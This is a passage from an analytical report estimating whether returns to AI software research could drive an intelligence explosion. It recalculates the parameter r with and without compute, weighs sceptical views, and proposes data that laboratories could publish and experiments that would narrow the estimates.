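Most of what remains comes from the step for experimental compute. The right multiplier for an estimate based on people alone is the share of past growth in effort that came from people:

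(0.33 × 0.86) / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.86) = 0.25

Davidson and Houlden used a labor weight of about 0.75, which in effect attributes three quarters of the growth in research effort to people and one quarter to compute. OpenAI's budget suggests that compute should have the larger share.

Their argument for the smaller cut is that the most informative experiments may be those close in size to the best current models. Laboratories can't run more of these than before, because the models have grown as fast as the supply of compute. If these experiments are the most informative, compute growth contributed little to past research, and ending it would slow research only a little. On a strict version of this view, the multiplier would be one.

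The view that only large experiments matter also makes it harder to argue that AI labour can replace compute. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments, they found that labour could not replace it at all. That estimate was weak, but anyone who holds this view should also worry that a fixed number of large experiments would limit progress, however many AI researchers there were.

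The recalculation leaves out Forethought's other steps, which partly offset each other. Forethought starts from a value higher than 1.15 and adds 45 percent for post-training, but removes about 60 percent for hardware scale and worsening returns combined. Including those two reductions would lower the 0.57 to about 0.22.

### The case that r could exceed one

Chan and colleagues conclude from Ho and Whitfill's paper counts that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they call the evidence preliminary. They also argue that r could be higher than the published figures, partly because most estimates leave out post-training and better tools for models.

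The operation count of 0.99 covers only pretraining. The time-horizon method, which includes some post-training, gives 1.27, and Epoch AI's best guess for all of training is 2.30. With compute counted, r rises from 0.86 with the operation count to 1.10 with the time-horizon estimate and 1.99 with Epoch AI's. No other input with published support raises r this much.

Even the higher of the two gives an r of only 0.66 with a fixed stock of chips. For r to reach one with that stock, efficiency would have to grow by 3.5 log points, or about 33-fold, each year, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range of twofold to fiftyfold. Less growth is needed if better training also makes AI researchers more useful. At Davidson's value of two doublings of labour per doubling of training efficiency, r rises from 0.66 to 1.31.

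The published ranges therefore allow an explosion on fixed chips, but only if efficiency grows fast and the benefit from capability is large, or if compute plays a much smaller role than OpenAI's budget implies.

Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress would accelerate, using the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

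This result depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 implies increasing returns to adding researchers, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the frictions. With a λ of 0.5 and the same r, each doubling would take 91 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold acceleration would take 44 months. Both cases meet the usual definition of an explosion, but a government would have more than twice as long to respond in the slower one.

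### The case that the data cannot say

Ho and Whitfill are more sceptical of their estimates than most people who cite them. They had only one average growth rate of efficiency for each field, so they had to assume that progress was constant. They also doubt the law of motion. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, while a software intelligence explosion would multiply research labour many times within a few years.

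They raise a further problem that better data on growth rates would not solve. The standard model describes a growing number of AI researchers, but most people think of an intelligence explosion as AI becoming smarter. Measuring intelligence instead of efficiency could raise r, because smarter researchers may be far more productive, or lower it, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

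Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion from simulations. Efficiency growth is the most important input to those simulations and also the one sources disagree on most, with estimates differing by an order of magnitude.

The recalculation supports the sceptics on the historical value of r. With compute counted, the interval for efficiency growth alone gives anything from 0.50 to 1.60. The result is clearer for fixed chips, where the same interval gives 0.17 to 0.53. But it assumes the Cobb-Douglas form, and the evidence on whether labour can replace compute is too poor to confirm that. If researchers could easily replace chips, the threshold for r would be one again, and the estimates would lie on both sides of it.

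### What laboratories could publish

Laboratories already have most of the data that would narrow these ranges. The table lists each missing series and the uncertainty it would reduce.

| Series | Part of the estimate it would improve | Effect on r today |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed for a fixed performance, at several scales | growth of learning methods | 0.67–2.15 |
| Staff by type of work | growth of human effort | 0.90–1.43 |
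| Research spending on people, experiments and AI labour | weights in the effort series, and the correction for fixed chips | 0.83–0.88, or 0.21–0.36 with chips fixed |
| Utilization in training and serving | growth of throughput | 0.89–0.95 with compute counted |

The operation count would be the most valuable figure. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for the training compute of models released since 2024, because outside estimates have become unreliable. They also ask for efficiency measured at several scales. A laboratory could produce a yearly series of these measurements by training models to the same few targets each year with its latest methods.

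Cunningham and colleagues don't ask for a throughput series, but recording chip-hours during the same runs would provide one with almost no extra work. Suppose the operations needed for a target fall from 100 to 36 over a year, and the chip-hours on the same hardware fall from 100 to 30. Throughput then rose by a factor of 36/30, or 1.2. Of the total gain of 1.20 log points, 1.02 came from learning methods and 0.18 from throughput. For serving, the equivalent measure is the number of tokens a fixed model generates per chip-hour.

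The example uses index numbers because an estimate of r needs only growth rates. A laboratory could set every series to 100 in the first year and keep its actual staff numbers, chip counts and training costs secret. The split of spending is an exception because the estimate uses the shares themselves. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on compute for AI labour.

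Staff data and records of AI labour should use the same categories as the efficiency data, with separate counts for work on learning methods, training systems and serving.

Voluntary publication may not be enough, because laboratories have commercial reasons to hide how fast they are improving. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require standardized reports to public agencies and outside auditors. They note that current rules either don't properly cover how companies use AI in their own research or don't specify which indicators to report. Eth and Davidson propose that companies measure their software progress continuously and disclose it to trusted third parties.

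### Experiments that would help more

Even complete records would leave some questions open, because compute, staff and efficiency have all grown together. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, the most direct of which would randomly assign compute budgets.

In such a trial, a team with four times the compute should make progress about 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and compute's share is 0.67. If luck and skill typically make results vary by a factor of two between teams, detecting that difference reliably would take around 35 teams in each group. Few laboratories could spare 70 human teams, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead, which would be much cheaper. The results would then describe AI researchers, the relevant group for forecasting an explosion, though only at the agents' current level of skill.

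Another option, also from Cunningham and colleagues, is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Suppose the typical answers are 15, 30 and 50 percent. The combined gain then matches the Cobb-Douglas prediction, since 1.15 × 1.30 is about 1.50. These answers also imply a λ of 0.58 and a compute share of 0.65. If managers instead expected almost nothing from either input alone but 50 percent from both, that would imply that researchers could not replace compute. Managers may guess badly, but the survey would cost almost nothing and would help estimate λ, which cannot be inferred from the ratio of growth rates.

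Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that measure how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with old and new methods on old and new data, then compare the compute each combination needs. If most of the gains come from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely but still possible, because AI systems can filter text, check answers and build training environments themselves.

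Finally, they suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If most do, AI researchers could make progress with a fixed stock of chips by running many small experiments, and the correction for compute would shrink. This test also needs some runs close to frontier scale.
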